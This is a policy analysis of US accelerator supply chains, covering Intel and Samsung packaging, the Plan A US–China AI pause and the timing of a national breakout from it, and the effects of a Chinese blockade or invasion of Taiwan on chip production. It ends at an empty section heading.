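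Packaging is easier to move to Intel than logic chip production, because a company can use Intel's packaging plant without redesigning its chip for Intel's 18A process. Intel packages chips at Fab 9 in Rio Rancho, New Mexico. According to Intel's website, the plant's manager, Katie Prouty, has said that some customers come to Intel for advanced packaging first.

Intel's main method for joining dies side by side is EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge). Unlike CoWoS, it has no interposer. Intel sets small silicon bridges into the substrate where two dies meet. The bridges carry the dense connections between them, and the rest of each die connects directly to the substrate. TSMC's CoWoS-L also has silicon bridges, but they sit in an interposer.

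Leaving out the interposer saves a step and makes it easier to build very large packages. Intel says it can already build packages about eight times the reticle limit and expects to exceed 12 times by 2028 (StorageNewsletter, *Intel’s US Advanced Packaging Enables Next-Generation AI Semiconductors*). But the substrate becomes harder to make, because each bridge must be placed precisely. Substrates come mostly from Japan and Taiwan, so an accelerator packaged in New Mexico could still depend on a Taiwanese part. In July, Intel named substrates, wafers and memory among the industry's worst shortages.

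A newer version, EMIB-T, runs connections vertically through the bridges, which helps supply power to the dies above. Intel designed it for future generations of HBM, according to Zawya's *Intel Foundry gathers customers and partners, outlines priorities*. Tan said in July that yield and reliability were on target and that Intel was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. He gave no figures for yield or monthly capacity, so outsiders cannot tell how many accelerators the lines could handle.

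Intel could package the dies that TSMC makes in Phoenix. Intel's EMIB packaging technology can join dies from different foundries, and Intel has already used it to combine TSMC-made logic dies with HBM in Ponte Vecchio, a data center GPU from the early 2020s. Trucks could carry wafers from Phoenix to Intel's packaging plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, in a day.

Existing Blackwell dies would not fit Intel's packaging as they are, however, because Nvidia laid out their connections for CoWoS-L. Nvidia would need a new substrate and probably changes to the die's outermost layers, and would then have to test the new package. This should take much less time than moving the logic to 18A, but probably still a year or more. TSMC would also have to send its wafers to a competitor, though a US government in the middle of a breakout could presumably insist on it.

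On November 18, 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to Intel's EMIB packaging, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). It will use EMIB for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service. 박 reports that this agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract, so the two announcements do not describe a single Microsoft accelerator that Intel both makes and packages. The companies did not name the chip or say when production would start. Microsoft designs general-purpose processors as well as accelerators, so the deal may not add any AI compute.

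Google's plans could matter more. It has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028, about as many as analysts expected Google to produce in all of 2026. Google had presumably not confirmed the booking by mid-November, because Microsoft was the first company to commit publicly. If the report is right, Intel would package more accelerators than any American plant does now, but TSMC would most likely make the logic dies.

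Much of the packaging could be done outside the United States. In April, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) described a multi-year expansion of its plants in Malaysia to serve packaging orders that will start to bring in revenue in 2027. Converge Digest reported that Intel and Amkor would also qualify EMIB, Intel's packaging technology, for production in South Korea by late 2026 and later expand it to Arizona. Packaging in Malaysia or South Korea would reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan, but the US government would still need another country's cooperation to obtain the finished accelerators.

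If Intel did all of Google's work in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, it would package about 250,000 TPUs a month there. TSMC's second Phoenix fab, due to start N3 production in 2027, could in principle supply the dies. The United States would then be able to turn wafers into finished accelerators domestically in 2028, using imported memory and substrates. This would require Google to order its dies from Phoenix and Intel to install enough packaging tools in Rio Rancho.

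### Samsung in Texas and Musk's Terafab

Samsung is building a fab in Taylor, Texas. When it announced the project in November 2021, it planned to start production in 2024. It later moved full-scale production to 2025 and missed that date too. The federal government awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion toward $37 billion of investment in Taylor and nearby Austin. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung chips, and Elon Musk said the Taylor fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip, so Tesla will probably take much of the early output. Nvidia or Google would have to redesign their chips to use Taylor, just as they would to use Intel's Fab 52. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but its memory fabs are in South Korea.

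Musk's plan, Terafab, is at an earlier stage. Intel announced in April 2026 that it would support the project with SpaceX, xAI and Tesla. Tan described Intel's part as a search for unconventional ways to make chip production more efficient, and gave no opening date or planned output. If construction began at the end of 2026 and took the two to three years that Wei gives as usual, the fab would open between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Musk's companies have never run a leading-edge fab, so Intel's help could save them years of process development, but they would still need time to construct the building and install the tools.

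### Whether Intel has recovered

The optimistic case for Intel rests on its recent progress. Tan says 18A yields were very poor when he became chief executive in March 2025. By July 2026 Intel had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake chip by about half since the start of the year. The foundry division's quarterly operating loss fell from $2.4 billion at the start of 2026 to $1.9 billion in the third quarter. Intel also raised $23 billion by selling shares in the autumn. It planned to spend $20 billion or more on equipment and buildings in 2026 and expects to spend considerably more in 2027, mostly in the United States.

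Intel has also become more willing to build before outside customers commit. In October 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, Tan said that Intel would add capacity only when it had committed demand from outside customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel committed to high-volume 14A production anyway, citing demand for its own products and encouraging progress with customers. The future of American-developed leading-edge processes now depends less on Intel finding one large customer.

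Sceptics point out that about 94% of Intel's foundry revenue still comes from Intel itself. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, argues that better processes don't fully measure the recovery while work on outside customers' programs is unfinished. Intel's new 18A-P contract could be large, or it could be a small order from a company that wants a second supplier or good relations with Washington. The US government converted Intel's federal awards into a 9.9% stake in August 2025, so customers may have political reasons to sign.

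The evidence favours the optimists on Intel as a maker of processors, because millions of people are buying the chips, but it favours the sceptics on Intel as a foundry for accelerators. A named accelerator with a production date and a yield for large dies would strengthen the optimists' case on accelerators more than another rise in Panther Lake's yield.

The government could shorten the wait by paying for a design before it needed one. If Nvidia or Google had an accelerator fully tested on 18A-P, Intel could deliver the first ones five to eight months after starting the wafers, instead of two or three years after a decision to begin. The design would be expensive, but far cheaper than a new fab. The company would have to update it for each generation, and Intel would have to keep enough wafers and packaging lines ready, which would mean making fewer of the processors it can already sell.

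## Leaving an agreed pause while Taiwan's factories are open

Any agreement to limit AI has to settle what happens to the factories that make accelerators. The most detailed proposal so far, *AI 2040* (usually called Plan A), would let them keep running. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. Plan A describes a US–China agreement that would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

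### Plan A's terms for chips and fabs

Under Plan A, TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC would ship AI chips only to licensed buyers, and American and Chinese inspectors would work in the factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains how the two governments would find the chips already made. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by Rodriguez and Cox, similarly puts about 99% of AI compute in data centers large enough to declare. Once found, the chips would move to licensed sites that the other country could audit.

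Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules under which buyers would need permission to resell chips, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them. The United States already requires some of this paperwork. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring companies that sell certain chips to China to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers.

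Plan A would cap AI capability while letting the number of chips grow. The two governments would raise the cap together, then hold it for several years at about the level of the best human experts. According to a supplement to the plan, quoted in Forethought's critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033, and 100 times larger again by 2040.

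Cheating would be very dangerous with so much compute, so Plan A would deter it by letting each country destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular permission messages from China to keep working. China's data centers would go to Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheating country's data centers. Fabs would also have to be in zones the rival could easily destroy, because otherwise the cheating country could soon replace its lost chips. Each country would keep some older chips in "cold storage" out of the rival's reach. The United States would hold 80% of these and China 8%, the same shares as before the deal.

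*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes a critic of the locations who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers. TheZvi replies that this is not an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work.

The plan also assumes that Taiwan would cooperate. Astral Codex Ten writes that the chip factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That may be a fair guess about how Taiwan would respond to a joint request from Washington and Beijing. But if Taiwan would follow Washington's wishes at the start of the agreement, it might well keep following them after Washington left.

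### A timetable for an American exit

Suppose the United States left an agreement of this kind at the end of December 2026, with American data centers still in the United States and Taiwan willing to help. The amounts below come from estimates in earlier sections.

| When | What becomes available | Amount | Taiwan's consent | Could inspectors see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Accelerators already in the United States | About 40 million H100e | Not needed | Only if they can check what the chips are computing |
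| First weeks | Finished accelerators meant for export | Part of the 22% of new compute that normally goes abroad | Needed for any still in Taiwan | Yes, buyers would miss deliveries |
| First 5 to 8 months | Accelerators already in production | 20 to 40 million H100e worldwide, most of it bound for the United States anyway | Needed | Yes, in the factories |
| Later in the first year | GPUs from switching the rest of TSMC's first Phoenix fab to Blackwell | 2 to 3.4 million H100e | Needed for packaging | Yes, orders would change |
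| 2028 | Arizona dies packaged in the United States | 2.8 million H100e a year for every 100,000 GPUs a month | Not needed for packaging | Yes |
| Late 2028 or 2029 | Accelerators with logic dies made by Intel | Unknown | Not needed, apart from some substrates | Yes |
| 2029 to 2031 | Output of fabs begun after the exit | Depends on the fab | Needed if TSMC builds them | Yes, from the start of construction |

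Plan A would not begin until about 2029, and by then the American packaging lines and perhaps Intel's first accelerators would already exist. The entries would stay in the same order, but fewer of them would depend on Taiwan's consent.

The chips that are available first are also the hardest to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to ensure none leave. Governments could start this immediately, but a company can begin a forbidden training run without moving any chips. To catch that, inspectors need equipment that checks what the chips are doing, which Astral Codex Ten estimates is one to two years from being ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between controlling where AI hardware goes and changing its design.

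Secret production would be much harder, because an accelerator would spend most of its five to eight months of production in plants where Chinese inspectors were working. If the United States expelled the inspectors from its own data centers, China would know at once that something had changed, but it would have little time to respond to the 40 million H100e inside, compared with months for the chips still in production.

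How long the United States would need to expand its compute depends on how fast the world's output grows. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that accelerator makers were adding about 3.8 million H100e a month at the end of 2026. If output kept growing 2.5 times a year and the United States took a share $q$ of it, then after $t$ months it would have added

$$A(t) = q \times 50 \times \left(2.5^{\,t/12} - 1\right)\ \text{million H100e}$$

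The table gives the months needed to multiply a starting stock of 40 million.

| Target | Usual 78% share, output growing | All output, still growing | All output, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the stock | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Three times | 15 | 13 | 21 |
| Ten times | 30 | 28 | 94 |

Taking every accelerator the world makes would save only a month or two. Growth at TSMC and the memory makers matters far more, especially for large targets. The shortages of N3 wafers and HBM make the middle column optimistic. If Taiwan refused to package chips for a breakout, almost nothing in the table would arrive in 2027.

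### Whether a breakout would need new chips

One reason to think the existing stock of chips is enough is that software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, improve themselves and so do the research faster. Plan A is meant to prevent this. Forethought describes the plan as pausing software progress on the brink of such an explosion. A country that left at that point could start one with the chips it had.

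Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and the two governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all the banned ones. It could also take compute away from ordinary customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab working at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Moving the customers' 45% to capability research would immediately raise the compute for that research by 90%. The United States would have to collect the entire world's accelerator output for more than seven months to gain as much from new chips.

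New chips might matter because AI research needs compute to test ideas, and automated researchers might soon have more ideas than they could test. Forethought accepts that this bottleneck might prevent a software explosion. If it did, a country would have to add hardware to pull far ahead, and almost all of that hardware would come through Taiwan. The country might also need many more chips to use an advanced AI across its economy and armed forces than to develop one.

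The AI Futures Project expects a covert project with 1.5% of a country's chips to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Today 1.5% of the American stock would be about 600,000 H100e. The estimate is good evidence that a small hidden stock would not be enough, but much weaker evidence about an open breakout, which could use more than 60 times as many chips.

New chips would also matter more if a rival destroyed the old ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will answer any bid to dominate AI with preventive sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If sabotage destroyed most American data centers, the United States would need new accelerators to recover. Plan A calls for fabs to be within the rival's reach for the same reason.

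The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relation holds for smaller increases, doubling compute makes it about 1.6 times as fast. The next table gives a rough comparison between a breakout that uses only today's American stock of accelerators and one that also receives every new accelerator in the world, assuming output grows 2.5-fold each year.

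| Time needed with existing accelerators alone | Time needed with all new accelerators as well |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Just under 3 months |
| 12 months | About 9 months |
| 36 months | About 19 months |

If today's stock of chips could produce a decisive advance within a year, losing Taiwan's output would delay the United States by about three months. If today's stock needed three years, the loss would nearly double the time. A government would not gain in either case by waiting for more chips before it began. For example, if it waited eight months for the stock to double, a process that would take a year on today's stock would finish about 15 months from now.

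How much Taiwan limits a breakout therefore depends mainly on how advanced AI is when the pause begins. Plan A pauses at a point where the existing stock of chips is probably enough, or close to it, so Taiwan is a weak limit. The earlier a pause begins, the more research is left to do after an exit, and the more a breakout would depend on new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, includes a version that builds up in stages from present conditions.

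### How growing compute shortens the warning

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long an agreement like Plan A could last if each country stayed in it only while that served its interests. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

$$\text{follower's speed} = \text{own research} + \delta \times \text{gap}$$

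Here $\delta$ is the share of the gap that closes each month through the spread of ideas, about 10.6%. Learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Neither country advances during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

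Gan then asks whether monitoring could still deter cheating. Each government prefers a joint pause to a race, but would gain most by advancing while the other stood still. In the example, the joint pause is worth 2.5 to each government, a race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. If monitors would discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and the other side has $w$ months in which to respond, honesty pays only if

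$$m \geq \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2 - 1.0}{2.5 - 1.0} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

Monitoring at rate $m$ lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and avoiding a race raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.056. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only while $w$ is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

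Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the date is sensitive to them. Halving the monitoring cost keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. If compute doubled every three months, it would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. An agreement that also required both countries to do the same safety research would last until month 25.5. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same example a leader that waited out the full three-year pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

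The figures of 12 and 5.7 months describe cheating by the follower, which in practice means China. An American breakout would be cheating by the leader, and in the main example Gan simply assumes that China would have 12 months to respond to that. A variant lets this time shrink as well. If the United States needed 12 months of full-speed work to gain a decisive lead at the start of the pause, then after $d$ months of pause it would need

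$$\tau(d) = 12 \log_2\left(1 + 2^{-d/12}\right)\ \text{months}$$

| Months into the pause | China's time to catch a paused United States | America's time to a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

In this variant China's time to respond runs short first, and support for the agreement ends at month 12.4.

Gan treats the growth of compute as given and does not discuss Taiwan, so the implications for Taiwan's fabs are inferred from the model. If governments let the fabs keep supplying both countries during a pause, compute would keep growing and shorten the warning. If they stopped all accelerator production at the start of the pause, both response times would stay at 12 months or more. In Gan's equations, an American breakout that took 12 months with growing compute would take about 17 months if compute did not grow.

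China would have to stop production too. Its own accelerators come mainly from SMIC, so a halt confined to Taiwan would slow the United States much more than China.

Some proposals would stop the growth of hardware. Forethought leans toward banning new compute and new fabs at first, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could lift such a ban later if it proved unnecessary, but would find it very hard to destroy fabs and data centers that had become valuable. The drawbacks are that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't, and that software advances are more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further and calls for getting rid of the advanced chips and the factories that make them.

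A halt could leave Taiwan's fabs open. Accelerators take up most CoWoS packaging but little of the advanced logic supply, so inspectors could probably stop most accelerator production at the packaging plants while phone and computer chip production continued. This would cost much less than closing the fabs, but it would also be easier to reverse. The fabs and their staff would still be working, so a country that left the agreement would only need to restart the packaging and memory lines and switch some wafers back to accelerators.

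### Whether dependence on Taiwan reassures China

American dependence on Taiwan could make a pause easier for China to accept. Inspectors at a few sites on the island could see an expansion months before the chips reached a data center, and China could threaten to interrupt the expansion. This argument doesn't appear in any of the plans above, but it follows from their terms. Plan A would deliberately build American fabs where China could destroy them, and China could already destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

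In Stratechery, Thompson comes closest to this argument, but from the opposite direction. He thinks that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's capacity, which its missiles could do without an invasion. He wants Chinese companies to be able to buy from TSMC so that China would also lose by attacking it.

That would make Taiwan safer, but it would weaken the threat meant to keep the United States in the agreement. Forethought finds the same problem in Plan A. If the United States cheated, China would have to start a round of destruction in which both countries lost their data centers, leaving the United States with a ten-to-one advantage in the chips left in cold storage. Chinese leaders might well decide to race instead. If China relied on TSMC too, they would have a similar reason not to attack its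 plants.

Even a credible threat against Taiwan would not affect the accelerators already in America. If the United States could use those to gain a decisive lead within a few months, China could destroy every TSMC plant on the first day and still fall behind. The threat is most useful to China if an American breakout would take years and need several times today's compute.

China also cannot count on Taiwan to refuse to help the United States leave the pause. Taiwan depends on American support for its security, so its government would find it hard to turn Washington down. But it would also know that China might attack the plants to stop a breakout, which gives it a strong reason to stay out. This uncertainty is dangerous because an unusual rise in orders, even one with an innocent explanation, might convince Chinese leaders that Taiwan would help and lead them to strike early.

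Moving fabs to Arizona weakens whatever reassurance the dependence on Taiwan gives, because China could threaten a plant in Phoenix only by threatening to attack the United States. The change will be small until about 2028, because dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, but it could be large by about 2030. If TSMC's Arizona campus has reached its planned size by then, makes only AI chips and has enough packaging nearby, it could supply about 58 million H100e a year, even if its chips are no faster than Blackwell. That is more than the total American stock at the end of 2026. The American stock will also be much larger by 2030, so the plants would add proportionally less to it.

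South Korea's supply of HBM would remain an outside check on a US breakout, but it might reassure China less than China's hold over Taiwan does, because China could not be sure that an American ally would refuse to supply one.

The United States could offer other assurances, such as Chinese inspectors in Phoenix and at the packaging plants, or chips that either government could halt remotely. Inspectors would give China warning, but they could not stop the United States from expelling them. A remote halt could stop the chips, unless American engineers had secretly disabled the mechanism.

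Moving chip production out of Taiwan would also give China less reason to attack the island, because an attack would do less to prevent a US breakout. A negotiator who wanted both a stable pause and a safe Taiwan would have to weigh this benefit against the loss of a check on the United States. The balance favours moving the fabs if the existing stock of chips is already enough for a breakout, because China would then lose little protection.

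## A blockade or invasion of Taiwan: what would stop and for how long

China could cut off Taiwan's chips in three main ways. It could turn back or inspect traffic to the island and leave the fabs alone, fight a war that wrecks them, or capture some of them in working order. The United States would lose new accelerators in every case, but for very different lengths of time.

| Scenario | What stops first | What follows | Likely gap in American supply |
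|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine or blockade, fabs intact | Fuel, if China acts only at sea; finished chips and Arizona's dies as well, if it also closes the air | Power cuts, then idle fabs | A few weeks to more than a year |
| War, fabs destroyed or disabled | Nearly everything at once | Less memory from South Korea, fewer materials from China | Years |
| Seizure, some fabs usable | Exports to the United States | Machines wear out without foreign parts | Years |

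### A quarantine or blockade

Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) event *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war, while a quarantine is presented as law enforcement. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could describe even a heavily armed operation as domestic policing. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that China would rather wear Taiwan down through friction over energy than use force.

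China already patrols the waters east of Taiwan that it would need to control in a blockade or invasion. CNA's *China launches coast guard patrol east of Taiwan* (2026) reported a "law enforcement" patrol there in July. Reuters' *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026) reported that by November Taiwan's coast guard was accusing the Chinese ships of harassing merchant vessels and trying to exert a fictional jurisdiction. On November 30, Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026) gave the Chinese view that the patrols were routine and lawful. Reuters' *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026) reported that Taiwan condemned them the same day as a violation of international law.

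A quarantine could disrupt shipping without sinking any ships. Hanacek and Richards draw this lesson in *Asymmetric Spending* from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, where a few strikes, some harassment and volatile insurance costs were enough to disrupt traffic. A ship stops when its owner, insurer or crew decides the voyage is too risky.

If China acted only at sea, Taiwan would run short of fuel before it lost the ability to export chips. Accelerators are light and valuable enough to ship by air, as wafers from Arizona already are, so TSMC could keep exporting them until it lacked power or materials. Bloomberg Economics, in a February 2026 study, expects that China would probably patrol the air too, and might require planes to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. A full air blockade would trap finished accelerators in Taiwan from the first day and leave dies made in Arizona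 with no packaging line to go to. The fabs in Taiwan could keep running for some weeks and store the chips they made.

### How long the power would last

Taiwan imports more than 94% of its energy, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). Natural gas supplied 43% of its electricity in 2024 and coal 39%, and the last nuclear plant closed in 2025. Gas is the weak point because it is hard to store. In April 2026, Chen Chung-hsien, a senior energy official, said Taiwan had about 11 days' supply onshore and planned to raise this to 14 days from 2027 (Taipei Times, 2026). About 30 gas shipments arrive each month (Taipei Times, March 2026), so the island depends on a tanker docking nearly every day.

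Oil stocks are much larger, and Taiwan's economy minister said in March that the country had enough crude for more than 100 days. But these stocks would do little to keep the fabs running, because oil generates only about 1% of Taiwan's electricity.

Taiwan had a partial test in 2026, when the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and stopped gas exports from Qatar, which had supplied a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas the year before. Taiwan replaced 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April, according to Taipei Times. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) reported that by May Taiwan had avoided any electricity shortage and expected to have enough gas through September. But the replacement cargoes also came by sea, so finding another seller would not help if China turned every tanker away. Chen similarly pointed out that reserves kept in Japan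 or South Korea would be useful only if ships could deliver the gas during hostilities. In July, as the Chinese patrols expanded, Taiwan's government held tabletop and live exercises for an energy crisis, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026).

Taiwan would still have some electricity on the twelfth day, because coal plants could keep running and the government could ration power. *Lights Out?* examines how the shortage would develop, using 26 war games that Cancian and Heginbotham ran for CSIS. In most of the games, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate, from Chinese crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on the Chinese mainland and on American bases in Japan. In five "free-play" games, the players could choose how far to escalate. The games covered 20 simulated weeks, and the researchers used models to estimate how many merchant ships were available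 each week, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity Taiwan could generate.

In the researchers' baseline scenario, nothing got through. Coal would run out in week nine and electricity would fall to 20% of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. At that level all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking, Defense News (2025) reported. If Taiwan had built up its stocks and made other preparations, it could still generate about 80% of its normal electricity around week nine.

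The games themselves produced a wide range of results:

| Game | Electricity in Taiwan | Losses on the American and Taiwanese side |
|---|---|---|
| China attacks ships offshore, the United States escorts convoys | Falls to 35% of normal, then recovers fully by week 20 | More than 100 merchant ships, dozens of warships |
| China bombs the grid and strikes US bases, the United States spares the mainland | Meets 24% of demand | 153 merchant ships, 33 warships |
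| Taiwan has hardened its grid, ships are plentiful, the United States is more aggressive | Meets most of demand | Many cargo ships still get through |

All five free-play games led to naval combat, although most players were reluctant to escalate. CSIS concluded that a blockade would not be an easy or safe option for China.

CSIS measured electricity, cargo and casualties, so the effect on accelerators has to be inferred. Chipmakers could fare badly even in a game that ends well for Taiwan. If electricity fell to 35% for several weeks, the government would have to choose between fabs, homes and hospitals, and a fab that loses power cannot immediately resume normal production. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, says that a stopped fab usually needs at least 90 days to return to normal, as 商傳媒's *前英特爾執行長示警台灣能源風險* (2026) reported. Taiwan's economics ministry answered that its chip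 industry had kept producing through strong earthquakes, the pandemic and several energy crises. Those examples show recovery from short shocks, when fabs still had fuel and suppliers to return to, but they might have neither at first after a long blockade.

The delay does not end when the fabs restart. If a blockade lasts $B$ months, the fabs take $R$ months to recover, and a new wafer takes $L$ months to become an accelerator, the first accelerators from new wafers arrive after

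$$T = B + R + L$$

months. For a blockade of 20 weeks that stops the fabs, with Gelsinger's 90 days and the usual five to eight months of production, that is 13 to 16 months. Some accelerators would come sooner, because packaging lines could finish stored dies in about two months and some half-made wafers would survive. A three-week blockade that never interrupts the power would cost little more than three weeks, since the chips made in the meantime could leave as soon as planes did. The outcome for American AI therefore depends heavily on whether the fabs lose power, which would probably happen, if at all, between the second week and the ninth.

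Chipmakers might also run short of materials. Taiwan's officials say the helium they need can come from Australia and the United States, but those shipments would have to cross the same blockade.

### War

An invasion would stop production much faster. Bloomberg Economics expects China would probably open with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and might sever undersea cables. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industry, so even accurate missiles could damage fabs. Engineers might also refuse to work during a siege. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a *New York Times* investigation by Mickle, reports that much of the industry is in Hsinchu, beside the island's best beaches for an amphibious landing. A fab can also stop without being hit, as happened in 2025 after a power failure at a gas supplier in Phoenix.

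The conflict would also disrupt American factories. HBM from South Korea would have to leave a region where two navies were fighting, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that South Korean and Japanese ports would lose capacity. China could also stop exports to American chipmakers. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Even a small share matters because one missing material can stop a production line.

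TSMC's Phoenix campus would lose support from Taiwan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that the campus depends on about 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other staff. They would presumably stay in Arizona during a war and could keep the established N4 process running for some time. Starting N3 in the second fab would be much harder without help from Taiwan.

### Captured fabs

China would have trouble using a fab even if it captured one intact. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that China could not operate TSMC's plants because they need continued access to American and allied technology, which Washington would presumably withhold.

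A fab captured in an invasion would still depend on foreign suppliers. An extreme ultraviolet lithography tool makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and the tin gradually dirties the mirrors. The fab relies on ASML for replacement parts and specialist help with these tools. Other machines have similar needs, and the fab also uses very pure chemicals, many of them from Japan. The occupiers would also need the fab's engineers to keep working for them, including those with the skills and contacts to leave.

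CFR's conclusion is probably too strong for the first few months. A captured plant would contain spare parts, chemicals and the patterned masks for chips already in production, so staff who cooperated could finish some wafers. China could also run the older lines for longer, since SMIC has years of experience with older lithography tools. But the advanced lines would deteriorate, and accelerators would still need HBM, which South Korea would have strong reasons to stop selling. China's most dependable gain would be the one-time seizure of finished chips, dies and memory.

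Captured fabs would be little more useful to the United States than destroyed ones. Bloomberg Economics notes that the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan even if the island and China unified peacefully. After a war, China would be unlikely to make accelerators for American companies.

### Chip stocks and economic estimates

Estimates of how long chip stocks would last range from weeks to months. Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out "within weeks" of a blockade. A confidential 2022 McKinsey report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, described by Mickle, found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months. Both could be right, because Bloomberg's estimate covered all the industries that use chips, while McKinsey's covered rich companies at a time when buyers had stocked up after the pandemic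 shortage.

Accelerator makers have less inventory to draw on. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 would equal less than a week of the world's output at the end of 2026. But AI companies also need inventory less than carmakers do, because a data center can keep running the accelerators it has, while a car factory can't make cars without new chips. A crisis would therefore stop the growth of American AI compute long before it reduced the amount in use.

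The main economic studies pay little attention to this difference, because they treat chips as something that factories use up.

| Study and event | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey report, 2022: Taiwan's chips cut off | −11% | −16% | Not reported |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026: blockade | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026: US–China war | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |

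The figures are changes in economic output, and Bloomberg's cover the first year. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. According to SETN's *美國AI命脈握在台灣* (2026), the Hudson Institute more recently estimated that losing Taiwan's supply chain would cost the United States $1.6 trillion, compared with $2.5 trillion in the McKinsey report.

Bloomberg Economics adds up the effects of missing chips, disrupted trade and falling markets. It assumes that each industry's output falls in proportion to its chip supply. In a blockade, makers of advanced electronics lose 60% of their output, and makers of cars and home electronics lose 30%. In a war, their production outside China falls by 75% and 65% respectively. The results depend heavily on the assumption that losses are proportional. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, the loss to the world in a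 war would exceed 15%. Bloomberg also assumes that a blockade or war lasts a year, although it thinks a blockade would end much sooner and a war of a few months is plausible.

None of these totals is a good measure of the damage to AI. Bloomberg assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, presumably because it counts a wider range of processes than the 90% estimates do. The loss of accelerators would be close to total, since nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. Bloomberg also warns that its model may understate the financial shock, because so much American investment depends on optimism about AI. If share prices collapsed, companies might be unable to pay for new data centers even once chips were available again. The McKinsey report misses most of the accelerators now in use, because the industry association commissioned it in 2022, before they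 existed.

### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

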